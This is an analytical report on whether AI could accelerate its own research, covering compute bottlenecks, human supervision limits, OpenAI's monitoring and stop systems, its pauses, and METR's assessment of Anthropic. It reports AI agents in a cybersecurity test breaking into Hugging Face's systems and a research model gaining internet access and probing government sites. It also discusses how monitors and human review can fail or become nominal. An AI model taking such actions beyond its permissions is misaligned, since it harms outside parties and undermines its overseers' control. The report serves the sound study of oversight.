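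The high figure for the human share is uncertain because it assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length and that METR's 96 tasks have the same mix of lengths as AI research. A short decision about which project to drop could be harder to automate than a week of programming. If such decisions are the weak links, longer time horizons would not remove them at the estimated rate.

Tadepalli's model also counts only the computing power that runs AI researchers. It leaves out experiments, which could hold back progress even after AI has taken over every human task. Aghion and colleagues argued more generally that growth eventually depends on the essential input that improves least. They compared computers, which have become about 100 billion times as fast since the Second World War, with power plants, which have little room to improve because of physical laws.

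### Two opposite estimates of the compute bottleneck

If experimental compute is fixed, the condition for an explosion again depends on σ, which now measures how well labour can replace experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) derives this condition for AI that can fully replace human researchers. The middle column gives the result in terms of λ and β.

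| Labour and compute | Condition for an explosion | With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| σ above 1 | λ is larger than β | met |
| σ = 1 | λ × labour's weight is larger than β | met if labour's weight is above 0.83 |
| σ below 1 | β is below zero, so ideas get easier to find | not met |

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations across OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, a period when computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If a company uses 2% more compute per employee when wages rise 1% relative to compute prices, σ is 2. Whitfill and Wu therefore compared compute per employee with the ratio of wages to compute prices, allowing for lasting differences between companies.

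This gave an elasticity of 2.58, so labour could easily replace compute. But the calculation treats a unit of compute as equally useful in every year, even though leading models kept growing. A researcher in 2024 might have needed a far larger experiment than one in 2016 to learn about the best models.

Whitfill and Wu then counted near-frontier experiments instead, dividing research compute by the compute used to train leading models. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative elasticities, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

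The same history supports both answers because the price of an experiment depends on its size. Computing power got cheaper and companies used much more of it per employee, which looks as if they were substituting it for labour. But companies also kept paying for frontier experiments even though the cost of these rose faster than wages, which looks as if labour could not replace them.

The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct record of research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of frontier experiments constant, which they acknowledge could make the second estimate badly wrong. They also filled in many missing wages from sources such as job advertisements, and their staff counts include people who do no research.

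The first estimate is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. Using only data from 2020 onwards lowered it to 1.49, and calculating compute prices differently lowered it to 0.89. That last figure is below the threshold of 1, but close enough that the difference could be noise. The data also come from a period when people did the research. An AI workforce could be thousands of times larger, and the elasticity might change over that range.

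In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill conclude that the existing evidence is shakier than most people realise and that experiments are the best way to improve it. An AI company could, for example, give similar teams different amounts of computing power and compare their progress.

An acceleration could continue for some time even if σ is below 1. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a σ of about 0.83, where an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI would make software progress at most about 30 times as fast. This is close to the ceiling of 32 in the earlier table, although the limit here is compute rather than human labour.

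The ceiling also depends heavily on the weight given to compute. At the same elasticity, it is about 8-fold if compute has a weight of two thirds and about 240-fold if it has a weight of one third. A 30-fold speed-up would fit a year's progress into 12 days. At that speed, people would have little reason to think that compute was holding AI back, at least until ideas became much harder to find.

### Do better algorithms depend on more compute?

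In the growth equation, a company can keep finding better algorithms with the chips it already has, but past progress may not have worked that way. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the inventions responsible.

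Researchers began with a small, modern Transformer and changed one component at a time, measuring how much extra compute the model needed to reach the same performance. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, the tested improvements made training 7.9 times as efficient, compared with 21.7 times if their separate effects had multiplied. Even with generous allowances for untested improvements, the total efficiency gain for small models was less than 100-fold.

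In experiments with models of different sizes, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an older kind of neural network, grew with scale. It was about 8-fold at a modest level of performance and 29-fold at a higher one. Extending the trend to the compute typical of notable models in 2023 gives an advantage of about 350-fold. A better way of dividing compute between model size and training data also helped more at larger scales.

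In total, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain by 2023. Measured in doublings, 88% of that gain came from the switch to Transformers and the better division of compute. On this account, much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady stream of new ideas came from a few ideas that became more valuable as companies bought more chips.

That would weaken the case for an explosion on fixed hardware. Efficiency might rise more slowly once compute stopped growing, and researchers might miss good ideas, because a method that will be valuable at large scale can look ordinary in a small test. Existing estimates of the returns to research could also be too high if they count gains from additional chips as gains from research.

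However, the main result rests on a long extrapolation. The largest model in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and small errors in the measured trend make a large difference at 2023 scales. The 2024 study tested for this kind of scale-dependent progress by fitting statistical models to historical results and found little. Its method was less direct than a controlled experiment, but its data covered much larger models.

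According to a figure Cunningham and colleagues cite, algorithmic progress made it 700 times as easy to train a model to the level of GPT-2 between 2019 and 2026. This is also hard to explain by scale. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so the switch from older networks cannot be the reason. Better training data may be part of it, and Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data.

The finding also concerns past growth. A company that stops buying chips keeps its very large stock and could still discover methods that work well at that scale, but it could not make today's methods more valuable by moving to a larger scale.

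### Where the research compute goes

AI companies already spend most of their research computing budget on experiments and other work besides the final training of released models. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts the share for training runs that produced released models at 9.6%, with the rest going to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. The share for final training runs was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies that published their spending when they went public.

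These are shares of spending rather than of calculations. Chips often sit idle between experiments, so research probably accounts for less than 90% of the calculations. The OpenAI figure also relies on press reports of investor documents and on Epoch's estimates of what each model cost to train.

A "third of training compute" can conceal a lot of work, since most of the OpenAI spending labelled as training did not pay for a final run. Whitfill and Wu's estimates of σ would still hold if the true ratio of experiments to final runs was higher than they assumed but constant, though they might not if the ratio changed over the decade.

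High spending on experiments is consistent with a serious computing bottleneck, but much of that spending could also be waste that AI researchers could avoid. If half of a company's experiments either fail because of bugs or test ideas that a more careful researcher would have rejected, better AI labour could double the number of useful experiments with the same chips.

### Whether experiments can get cheaper

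Eth and Davidson argue that more efficient algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a company needs half the compute to train a test model of a given ability, it can run twice as many tests. If the number of useful experiments rose in proportion to A, both inputs to research would double whenever A doubled. Research effort would then double too, whatever the value of σ, and m would return to 1.1.

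The result differs in Whitfill and Wu's frontier version, where the company uses better algorithms to train a better model on the same chips. An experiment at that model's scale still takes as many chips as before, so the number of frontier experiments does not rise. If σ is below 1, m then falls to 0.5.

Between these extremes, the number of useful experiments might grow as A^e. If experiments are the scarce input, m is 1 + eλ − β in the long run, and growth accelerates only if e is above 0.83, which means each doubling of A must provide more than about 1.8 times as many useful experiments. That is demanding, but companies might meet part of the requirement by learning more from small tests. A researcher who can predict the result of a large experiment from one a thousandth of its size can run a thousand times as many.

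A one-off improvement in prediction raises the pace without changing m. Growth would keep accelerating only if prediction kept improving as AI does. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest this will be difficult for methods whose advantage appears only at large scales. It should be easier for changes such as faster training code, where a small test often shows how much a large run will gain.

Companies can also buy more chips. If experimental compute is the scarce input and grows exponentially, A also grows exponentially in the long run, at a rate set by chip production and company budgets.

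### When compute binds before supervision

When compute is short, a limit on human supervision may not affect the pace of research. The reviewers in the earlier example can approve 240 changes a year, or 20 a month. If the company has only enough chips for 100 large experiments a month, and one in 20 finds a worthwhile change, the reviewers receive five changes a month. Hiring more reviewers, or abolishing human approval altogether, would not speed up research.

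If each experiment then needs only a quarter of the computing power, the company can run 400 a month and find 20 changes, which is the most the reviewers can handle. But if good ideas also become scarcer and only one experiment in 40 succeeds, the company finds only 10 changes a month, and computing power is again the limit.

The first limit reached is therefore likely to differ between kinds of research. Changes to ordinary code take little compute to test, and at Anthropic human review became the bottleneck for them. New architectures and training methods may need many large experiments before anyone has a result worth reviewing, so compute will probably run short before human reviewers do. A developer could require careful human approval without slowing this research much, at least until experiments need less compute or more chips arrive.

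## Whether human supervision stays a fixed limit

The calculations so far have mostly held human capacity constant. In practice, supervision consists of several jobs, and AI is taking them over at different speeds.

| Part of supervision | What AI does in 2026 | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing research directions | Proposes next steps and designs experiments on a given problem | Pick the problems and decide when to drop an approach |
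| Judging results | Reviews code changes, scores work and watches for dangerous behaviour | Write the scoring rules, decide which results to believe and investigate serious alerts |
| Approving training runs | Tests the model and monitors the run | Decide whether a run starts, stops or resumes |
| Approving use or release | Attacks the model in tests and screens risky requests | Weigh the evidence and decide who may use the model |

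AI is doing more of the choosing and judging because it is getting better at both. People still give the approvals, mainly as a matter of policy.

### Choosing research directions

The most direct evidence on research choices is Anthropic's test of whether its models had better ideas than researchers who had taken a wrong turn. The test used 129 wrong turns from sessions in which a researcher and Claude worked on an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. The models saw only the work up to the wrong turn. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The score of Anthropic's best model rose from 51% to 64% in five months.

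With so few comparisons, each figure has a margin of error of eight or nine percentage points, so the rise is probably real but its size is uncertain. Nobody carried out the models' proposals, so the judge had to guess how they would have turned out.

The models scored about 20% on moments when the researcher had chosen well, which suggests that the judge did not simply prefer AI answers. If the 64% and 20% rates held for research decisions in general, researchers would have to choose badly more than two thirds of the time for the best model to win most decisions.

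Choosing the next step is also a smaller job than choosing the problem, but people do not need to choose a new problem for every piece of work. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of software errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. When one human decision can lead to that much work, the number of decisions people can make limits progress less, even if AI never learns to make those decisions.

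### Judging results

Liu and colleagues distinguish between feedback from people, from the environment (such as whether a program runs), and from other AI systems. A shortage of reviewers directly limits only feedback from people.

Anthropic already relies on AI judges to measure its own progress. According to a Claude judge, Claude finished 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026 without needing corrections, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also reports that its staff have corrected Claude, or taken over from it, less and less often over the past year. That could mean that Claude's work is better or that people are checking it less closely, though the company's other tests suggest that at least some of the improvement is real.

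At OpenAI, AI systems do most of the monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes small detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, that it produces. The detectors pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which alert staff if they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary.

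This monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers. If the same chips have to do both, they can do about 17% less of the monitored work. Because the computing power needed for monitoring grows in proportion to the work, monitoring slows research by a constant factor but does not cap it.

The people who answer the alerts could still become a fixed limit. Suppose one action in a million triggers an alert. If AI agents go from ten million actions a day to a billion, alerts rise from 10 a day to 1,000. To keep the workload the same, OpenAI would need a monitor that raised one-hundredth as many alerts per action and still caught the serious cases.

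### Approving training runs and the use of models

Cunningham and colleagues point out that regulation or slow adoption can keep people in jobs that AI could do as well and as cheaply. A company may also want a person to be accountable for decisions about risk.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on dangerous capabilities, requires an internal advisory group to recommend safeguards for a model. OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also proposed structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts at tasks. OpenAI aspires to make the documentation as thorough as the safety cases used in the aviation and nuclear industries.

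OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to outsiders. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document. Before staff use a model in their ordinary work, OpenAI tests how it behaves on replayed coding sessions and whether it stays within security limits. Before release, automated systems attack the model to find weaknesses, and outside organisations test the most capable models.

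These reviews slow the improvement loop by different amounts. A model can help build its successor once the company's own researchers can use it, so a long review before public release would delay revenue but might hardly slow research. The review before staff use matters more, because staff use gives the model access to the company's source code and internal systems. Even during this review, part of the loop continues, since researchers can already use the model in an isolated environment.

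### Ways to raise the ceiling

The earlier example had a limit of 240 approvals a year. If each takes eight hours, that is roughly one person's working year. A company could raise the limit in several ways.

A company could add supervisors. The Beijing business newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers into safety and reliability teams after security incidents in the summer of 2026. With ten reviewers instead of one, the limit in the example would be 2,400 approvals a year, or fewer if the reviewers had to coordinate. But a company can make such a transfer only a few times before it runs out of engineers, while the volume of AI work can keep multiplying.

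AI assistance has more room to grow. If AI does 90% of the checking for each change, one reviewer can approve 2,400 changes a year. If it does 99%, the reviewer can approve 24,000. Each further step towards full automation raises the limit by more than the last. This is the best reason to doubt that the limit will stay fixed, provided that AI reviewers are reliable enough that people don't need to recheck their work.

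People could also check a random sample. If they examine one change in ten, 2,400 changes can go ahead for the same effort. Sampling works well for common faults but badly for rare ones. If 22 of the changes share a fault, reviewers have about a 90% chance of seeing at least one of them. If only one change has the fault, the chance is 10%, so sampling would be a poor safeguard where a single bad change could do great harm.

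Finally, one approval could cover a larger batch of changes. As the earlier calculations showed, this helps only if the time to check a batch grows more slowly than the batch's benefit.

### If human time halves every year

Improvements of this kind might steadily shorten the human step. Suppose the step takes two months per generation in the first year, and that this time halves each year. To isolate the effect of the human step, assume machine work takes no time and each generation doubles AI capability.

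| Year | Human time per generation | Doublings during the year | Total doublings | Total if the step stays at two months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 months | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 1 month | 12 | 18 | 12 |
| 3 | about 2 weeks | 24 | 42 | 18 |
| 4 | about 1 week | 48 | 90 | 24 |
| 5 | about 4 days | 96 | 186 | 30 |

With the shrinking step, capability rises 64-fold in the first year, about 4,000-fold in the second and about 17 million-fold in the third. After three years it reaches a level that the constant step would reach only at the end of year 7. Computing power or some other input would surely run short long before 186 doublings, but the human step would no longer be the limit on progress.

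There is still no singularity, because each year contains a finite number of generations. But if the human time halves with every generation instead of every year, the steps take two months, one month, half a month and so on, for a total of four months. By Ord's theorem, the model then reaches infinity at a finite date.

How much the limit weakens therefore depends on why review gets faster. Training staff and reorganising their work take calendar time, however good the AI is. If the company instead hands more of the review to each new model, the human time needed could fall with every generation, and the limit would weaken fastest when progress was fastest.

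### Approval without examination

Review can also get faster because people stop examining what they approve. A person still signs off on each change, but too quickly to notice most faults. In the example, AI systems were proposing about 1,440 changes a year by month 24. The reviewer could clear them all by spending 80 minutes on each instead of eight hours. The records would show no queue and a human approval for every change, but the company would have let most of the work go ahead unchecked.

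It is hard to tell from what AI companies have published how common nominal review is. The eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's engineers merge is compatible with either careful or nominal review. An engineer who used to review code for one hour a day could check eight times as much, just as carefully, in eight hours, but one who used to spend two hours would need sixteen. Anthropic quotes one employee who describes days when everything breaks and they realise they no longer know what they have been doing. This is a single remark, but people who have lost track of their own projects are unlikely to be reviewing them well.

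OpenAI says its controls on research are strict partly because there are many training actions that nobody views one by one, 日本時事新聞 reports. People investigate alerts instead, which remains real supervision as long as they have time to do it properly.

Better measurements would help distinguish real review from nominal review. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics for how automation affects oversight and AI progress, including how researchers divide their time. Comparing the hours people spend on review with the amount of work they approve would settle the question about Anthropic's engineers. A company could also track how long changes wait for review, how many the reviewers reject, and how many it later has to undo.

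If reviewers used to reject 10% of an AI's changes and now reject 1%, the AI may have improved or the reviewers may be checking less carefully. A company could find out which by planting known faults among the changes. If reviewers still catch 90 out of 100 planted faults, the rejection rate probably fell because the AI's changes contain fewer faults.

### OpenAI's pauses

Unlike a required review or a speed limit, a pause delays progress only once, so it changes long-run growth only if it recurs.

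In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then halted reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. In August, its largest planned training run was still on hold while it gathered more evidence from smaller runs. OpenAI wrote that tighter security had brought "great cost and delays" to its frontier research. It gave safety and alignment work priority in moving to the new, more secure systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company also delayed parts of that model's development and release while it strengthened and tested protections.

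The second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI would resume only when confident in additional safeguards, and expected to pause again as AI developed. OpenAI also abandoned the affected training run and planned to start a new one, according to 北京商报.

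日本時事新聞 reports that in the September incident, the monitoring system detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the company did not stop the job for two and a half hours. Under OpenAI's August policy, staff were to pause the activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was a false alarm. OpenAI has since described a central system for stopping research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* puts the delay between a decision to intervene and the end of the model's output at no more than 35 seconds. With detection and shutdown this fast, the time people take to decide could easily be the longest part of the response.

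The pauses limited growth only mildly. Together they lasted about 25 days, or 7% of a year, though some work stayed on hold for longer. A company that had to stop for 11 days every time capability doubled could still fit up to 33 doublings into a year. Pauses of this length can give people time to repair a specific fault, but they would not keep AI progress close to a human pace.

### Whether a chosen ceiling can last

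People who favour a deliberate ceiling want time to find out what a new system does and respond before the next one arrives. OpenAI used its September pause to investigate the cause and add blocks at two independent layers of security. Anthropic wants the world to have the option of a slowdown so that alignment research and social institutions can keep up. The argument gets stronger as research speeds up. If AI made research 100 times as fast, a two-and-a-half-hour delay in stopping a job would allow about ten days of progress at the original pace.

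But faster research also means that a company that pauses falls further behind its rivals. During an 11-day pause, a rival that keeps working improves by 2% if capability doubles every year, and by 29% if it doubles every month. Ord similarly warns that acceleration would widen the gap between the leading AI system and one a few months behind it, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely. A company that pauses alone therefore risks the most when research is fastest, which is also when a pause is most needed.

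Anthropic argues that a single company can pause immediately, but that doing so would mainly change who is in front. A joint pause would need rules for what triggers it, what ends it and who decides, and a way to verify that everyone has stopped. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a company that secretly continued could take the lead.

Some of the people who would have to agree are at least interested. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had raised at a staff meeting the idea of a voluntary pause with rival companies, though agreement might be difficult. The heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic have called for a slowdown. President Donald Trump has not, and Condon quotes him as ruling out "putting on brakes" because the United States is ahead of China.

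Even if everyone respects a ceiling, it delays whatever good the next models would do in science and medicine. Some safety benefits could be lost too. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a brief period in which advances in AI give cyber defenders an advantage, because they can find and fix weaknesses before attackers have equally good tools. A pause by careful developers alone could waste part of that period. The paper still supports "pacing the frontier" through joint action by AI companies and government measures that change their incentives.

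OpenAI paused twice in 2026 without waiting for its rivals to do the same, which shows that competition does not make restraint impossible. However, both pauses followed embarrassing security failures and had a clear task to complete. A company would find it much harder to accept a limit that lasted for years, drove away customers and prevented harms that nobody could see.

Shared rules could reduce that disadvantage. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a plan that would require developers to show that their safeguards work before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but the plan does not yet specify the threshold or how to pass the check. This limit would rise whenever safeguards improved, unlike a fixed number of approvals. How much it slowed AI development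 would depend on how quickly developers could produce convincing evidence and how much of that work they could delegate to AI.

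## How strong the feedback is now

A growth model can show what follows from strong or weak feedback, but not how strong the feedback is now. To find out, researchers need to know how much progress a given amount of research produces, how much AI helps the people doing that research, and whether AI capability is rising faster than before. The best data on the last two questions date from 2026, and most come from one company, Anthropic.

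### Returns to research

The simplest way to estimate the returns to research, r, is to divide the growth rate of a technology by the growth rate of the research effort that goes into it. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) compares this method with more careful statistical ones. In one test case, the whole American economy, productivity grew by 1.41% a year from 1948 to 2014 while research effort grew by 5.15%, so the simple method gives an r of about 0.27. Bloom and colleagues had estimated 0.32 from the same data, and a full statistical fit gave about 0.25.

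These figures agree with one another, but the data behind them are weak. Productivity and research effort rose together so steadily that 67 years of data provide about as much information on the exponents λ and β as three independent observations. If research effort does drive productivity, the estimate of r is fairly precise. But Erdil and colleagues could not rule out, at the usual level of statistical significance, that effort as Bloom and colleagues measured it had no effect on productivity.

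Returns could be very different in software, where progress is also easier to measure. For the chess program Stockfish, Erdil and colleagues convert playing strength into computing efficiency. A gain of 100 points on Elo, the standard chess rating scale, corresponds to about a doubling in efficiency. A sudden jump in 2020, when Stockfish's developers added neural networks, complicates even this record.

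Effort is harder to count, because it could include only people who work on leading chess programs or everyone who works on programs that play games. Suppose a program's efficiency doubles every year. If the narrow group also doubles every year, counting only that group gives an r of 1, while counting the broad group gives 3.1 if it grows by 25% a year. The choice matters most in young fields, where a small group can grow very fast.

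Eth and Davidson's judgement that r is probably above 1 for AI software is based on historical estimates of this kind, so it has the same problems. For AI, even the rate of progress is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of annual growth in algorithmic efficiency ranging from 1.5-fold, for the initial training of small models, to tenfold, for the whole development process. The number of staff at leading companies grew two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI computing power grew about 3.3-fold. If research effort tripled each year, r could be anywhere from 0.4 to 2.1.

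### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues use a middle estimate in which efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so r is 1. They then ask how much each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to help research for progress to accelerate by itself.

The missing link is how much the index rises when algorithms improve. Across past models, each doubling of training compute went with a gain of about 4.5 points, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that a doubling of algorithmic efficiency is worth the same. In the units of their condition, the response is 6.5 points for each 2.72-fold increase, 2.72 being the base of natural logarithms. The condition becomes:

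1 × (gain in research effort per ECI point) × 6.5 > 1

Each extra point on the index must therefore raise research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Doubling efficiency raises the index by 4.5 points, which at 15% per point roughly doubles research effort. With r = 1, that is just enough to offset the greater difficulty of finding the next ideas. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had raised its research productivity by more than about 15%.

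To see how much a point has really been worth, Cunningham and colleagues start from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at the time had not established that AI sped engineers up at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold uplift. Spread over 16 points, that is:

ln(4) / 16 = 0.087, or about 9% per point

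At this rate, doubling efficiency raises research effort by only about half, so growth slows. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that progress is not yet accelerating by itself, though they think the value of each point has been rising.

The threshold moves a lot with the estimate of algorithmic progress. The table keeps the assumption that research effort triples each year.

| Annual growth in algorithmic efficiency | Returns to research (r) | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point |
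|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (initial training, small models) | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (initial training, largest models) | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold (initial training, the estimate used) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (whole development process, lower estimate) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold (whole development process, higher estimate) | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, 9% would already be enough, but that estimate is hard to reconcile with the index itself. The index rose 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, or about 17 points a year. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Combined with that growth, a threefold yearly gain in efficiency would produce about 17 points a year, and a tenfold gain about 25. This check is rough because little is known about the training compute of models released since 2024. If compute grew more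 slowly than before, algorithms account for more of the improvement.

### What the 9% leaves out

Several inputs on the other side of the comparison are also doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold uplift is very likely an overestimate. That figure also leaves out experiments. If experiments matter as much as labour, a fourfold gain in labour only doubles research effort, and the gain per point falls from 9% to about 4%.

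The figure could instead be too low, because it is an average over 16 points and the recent ones may have added more. If the first eight points had brought no uplift and the last eight had brought all of it, each of those last eight would have added 17%, which is above the threshold. The estimate also mixes two models, since staff reported the fourfold uplift for Claude Mythos Preview and the 16 points belong to Opus 4.8.

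Cunningham and colleagues suggest a way to avoid relying on self-reports. With a better model, a company can do more research with the same number of copies, and older estimates imply that a gain of one ECI point is worth roughly as much as running 15% to 30% more copies. The effect on research as a whole depends on the share of the research budget spent on running AI. To reach the 15% threshold, that share would have to be about half if the upper estimate is right, and practically all if the lower one is.

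No company has published the share, but it is clearly rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the portion of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. That is a large increase in AI labour, but it cannot be repeated many times because a share cannot exceed 100%.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR studied Anthropic by first examining whether progress had sped up, and then why. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

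METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the rate had been closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

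Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the estimate was about 1.7 before the newest internal models were added to the data. With only public models, he writes, one could still argue that Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise unchanged trend.

When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would make the comparison misleading. The difference matters for the growth models because a 1.4-fold pace requires far less help from AI than a 1.9-fold one.

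### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

A faster pace doesn't by itself show that AI is speeding up its own development. Epoch AI found that the best ECI scores began rising 90% faster in April 2024, when AI agents were doing little research. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that reasoning models' scores rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. Developers had found a better method and used more computing power for it, and the ECI accelerated about as much as Anthropic's index did later.

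METR's comparison period starts in March 2024, so most of it falls after that earlier change, and the new acceleration is in addition to that change. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation.

METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration and that other factors were more important in late 2025. On the simplest reading, AI contributes 0.72 of the extra 0.9, so without the other factors the pace would be about 1.7 times the old one.

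Outsiders cannot check the reasoning behind the 80%. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe which kinds of evidence were missing. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full publication might not have settled the matter.

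The result is still informative, because some well-informed people had expected less. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### Anthropic's statement in August

Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic, in its own August 2026 assessment, said AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. Anthropic had become less confident about this because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in its models.

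The private version of the document was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

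The exact number mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of capability progress from before AI contributed much. According to Cotra's summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company must observe or expect progress at that rate, and AI must be a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic said in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Cotra thinks it already has.

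Anthropic's August statement and METR's later estimate are closer than the headlines suggest. If AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7, Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" was defensible. But the uncertainty range is 1.3 to 3, so a rule with a threshold of 2 can't work as a precise trigger.

### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more, perhaps tenfold.

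Cotra first argues that if training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithmic efficiency has to grow more than twice as fast as before for effective compute to grow twice as fast. She estimates that it would have to grow about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, but widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are uncertain.

How much faster efficiency must grow depends on how much of past progress came from algorithms. If algorithms contributed two thirds, efficiency must grow 2.5 times as fast, and if they contributed half, it must grow three times as fast. The figures in Cunningham and colleagues' calibration imply a contribution of about 42%, which would require growth 3.4 times as fast. Cotra's range is therefore reasonable, though perhaps a little low.

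She next assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally in the search for better algorithms. Under the Cobb–Douglas formula, doubling labour alone then multiplies the pace of progress by the square root of two, so the labour uplift required is the square of the speedup. Making progress 2 to 3 times faster therefore requires a labour uplift of 4 to 9 times.

Squaring magnifies every uncertainty in the earlier steps. The table shows the calculation for different estimates of the overall pace. It uses METR's guess that AI causes 80% of the acceleration and assumes that algorithms contributed half of past progress.

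| Overall pace compared with before | Pace due to AI alone | Pace of algorithmic progress needed | Research uplift needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.24 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 1.4 (all developers included) | 1.32 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 1.9 (main index estimate) | 1.72 | 2.4 | 6 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 18 |

The equal weights are also a guess. In the row for 1.9, giving labour a weight of two thirds lowers the required uplift from 6 to about 4, and a weight of one third raises it to about 15.

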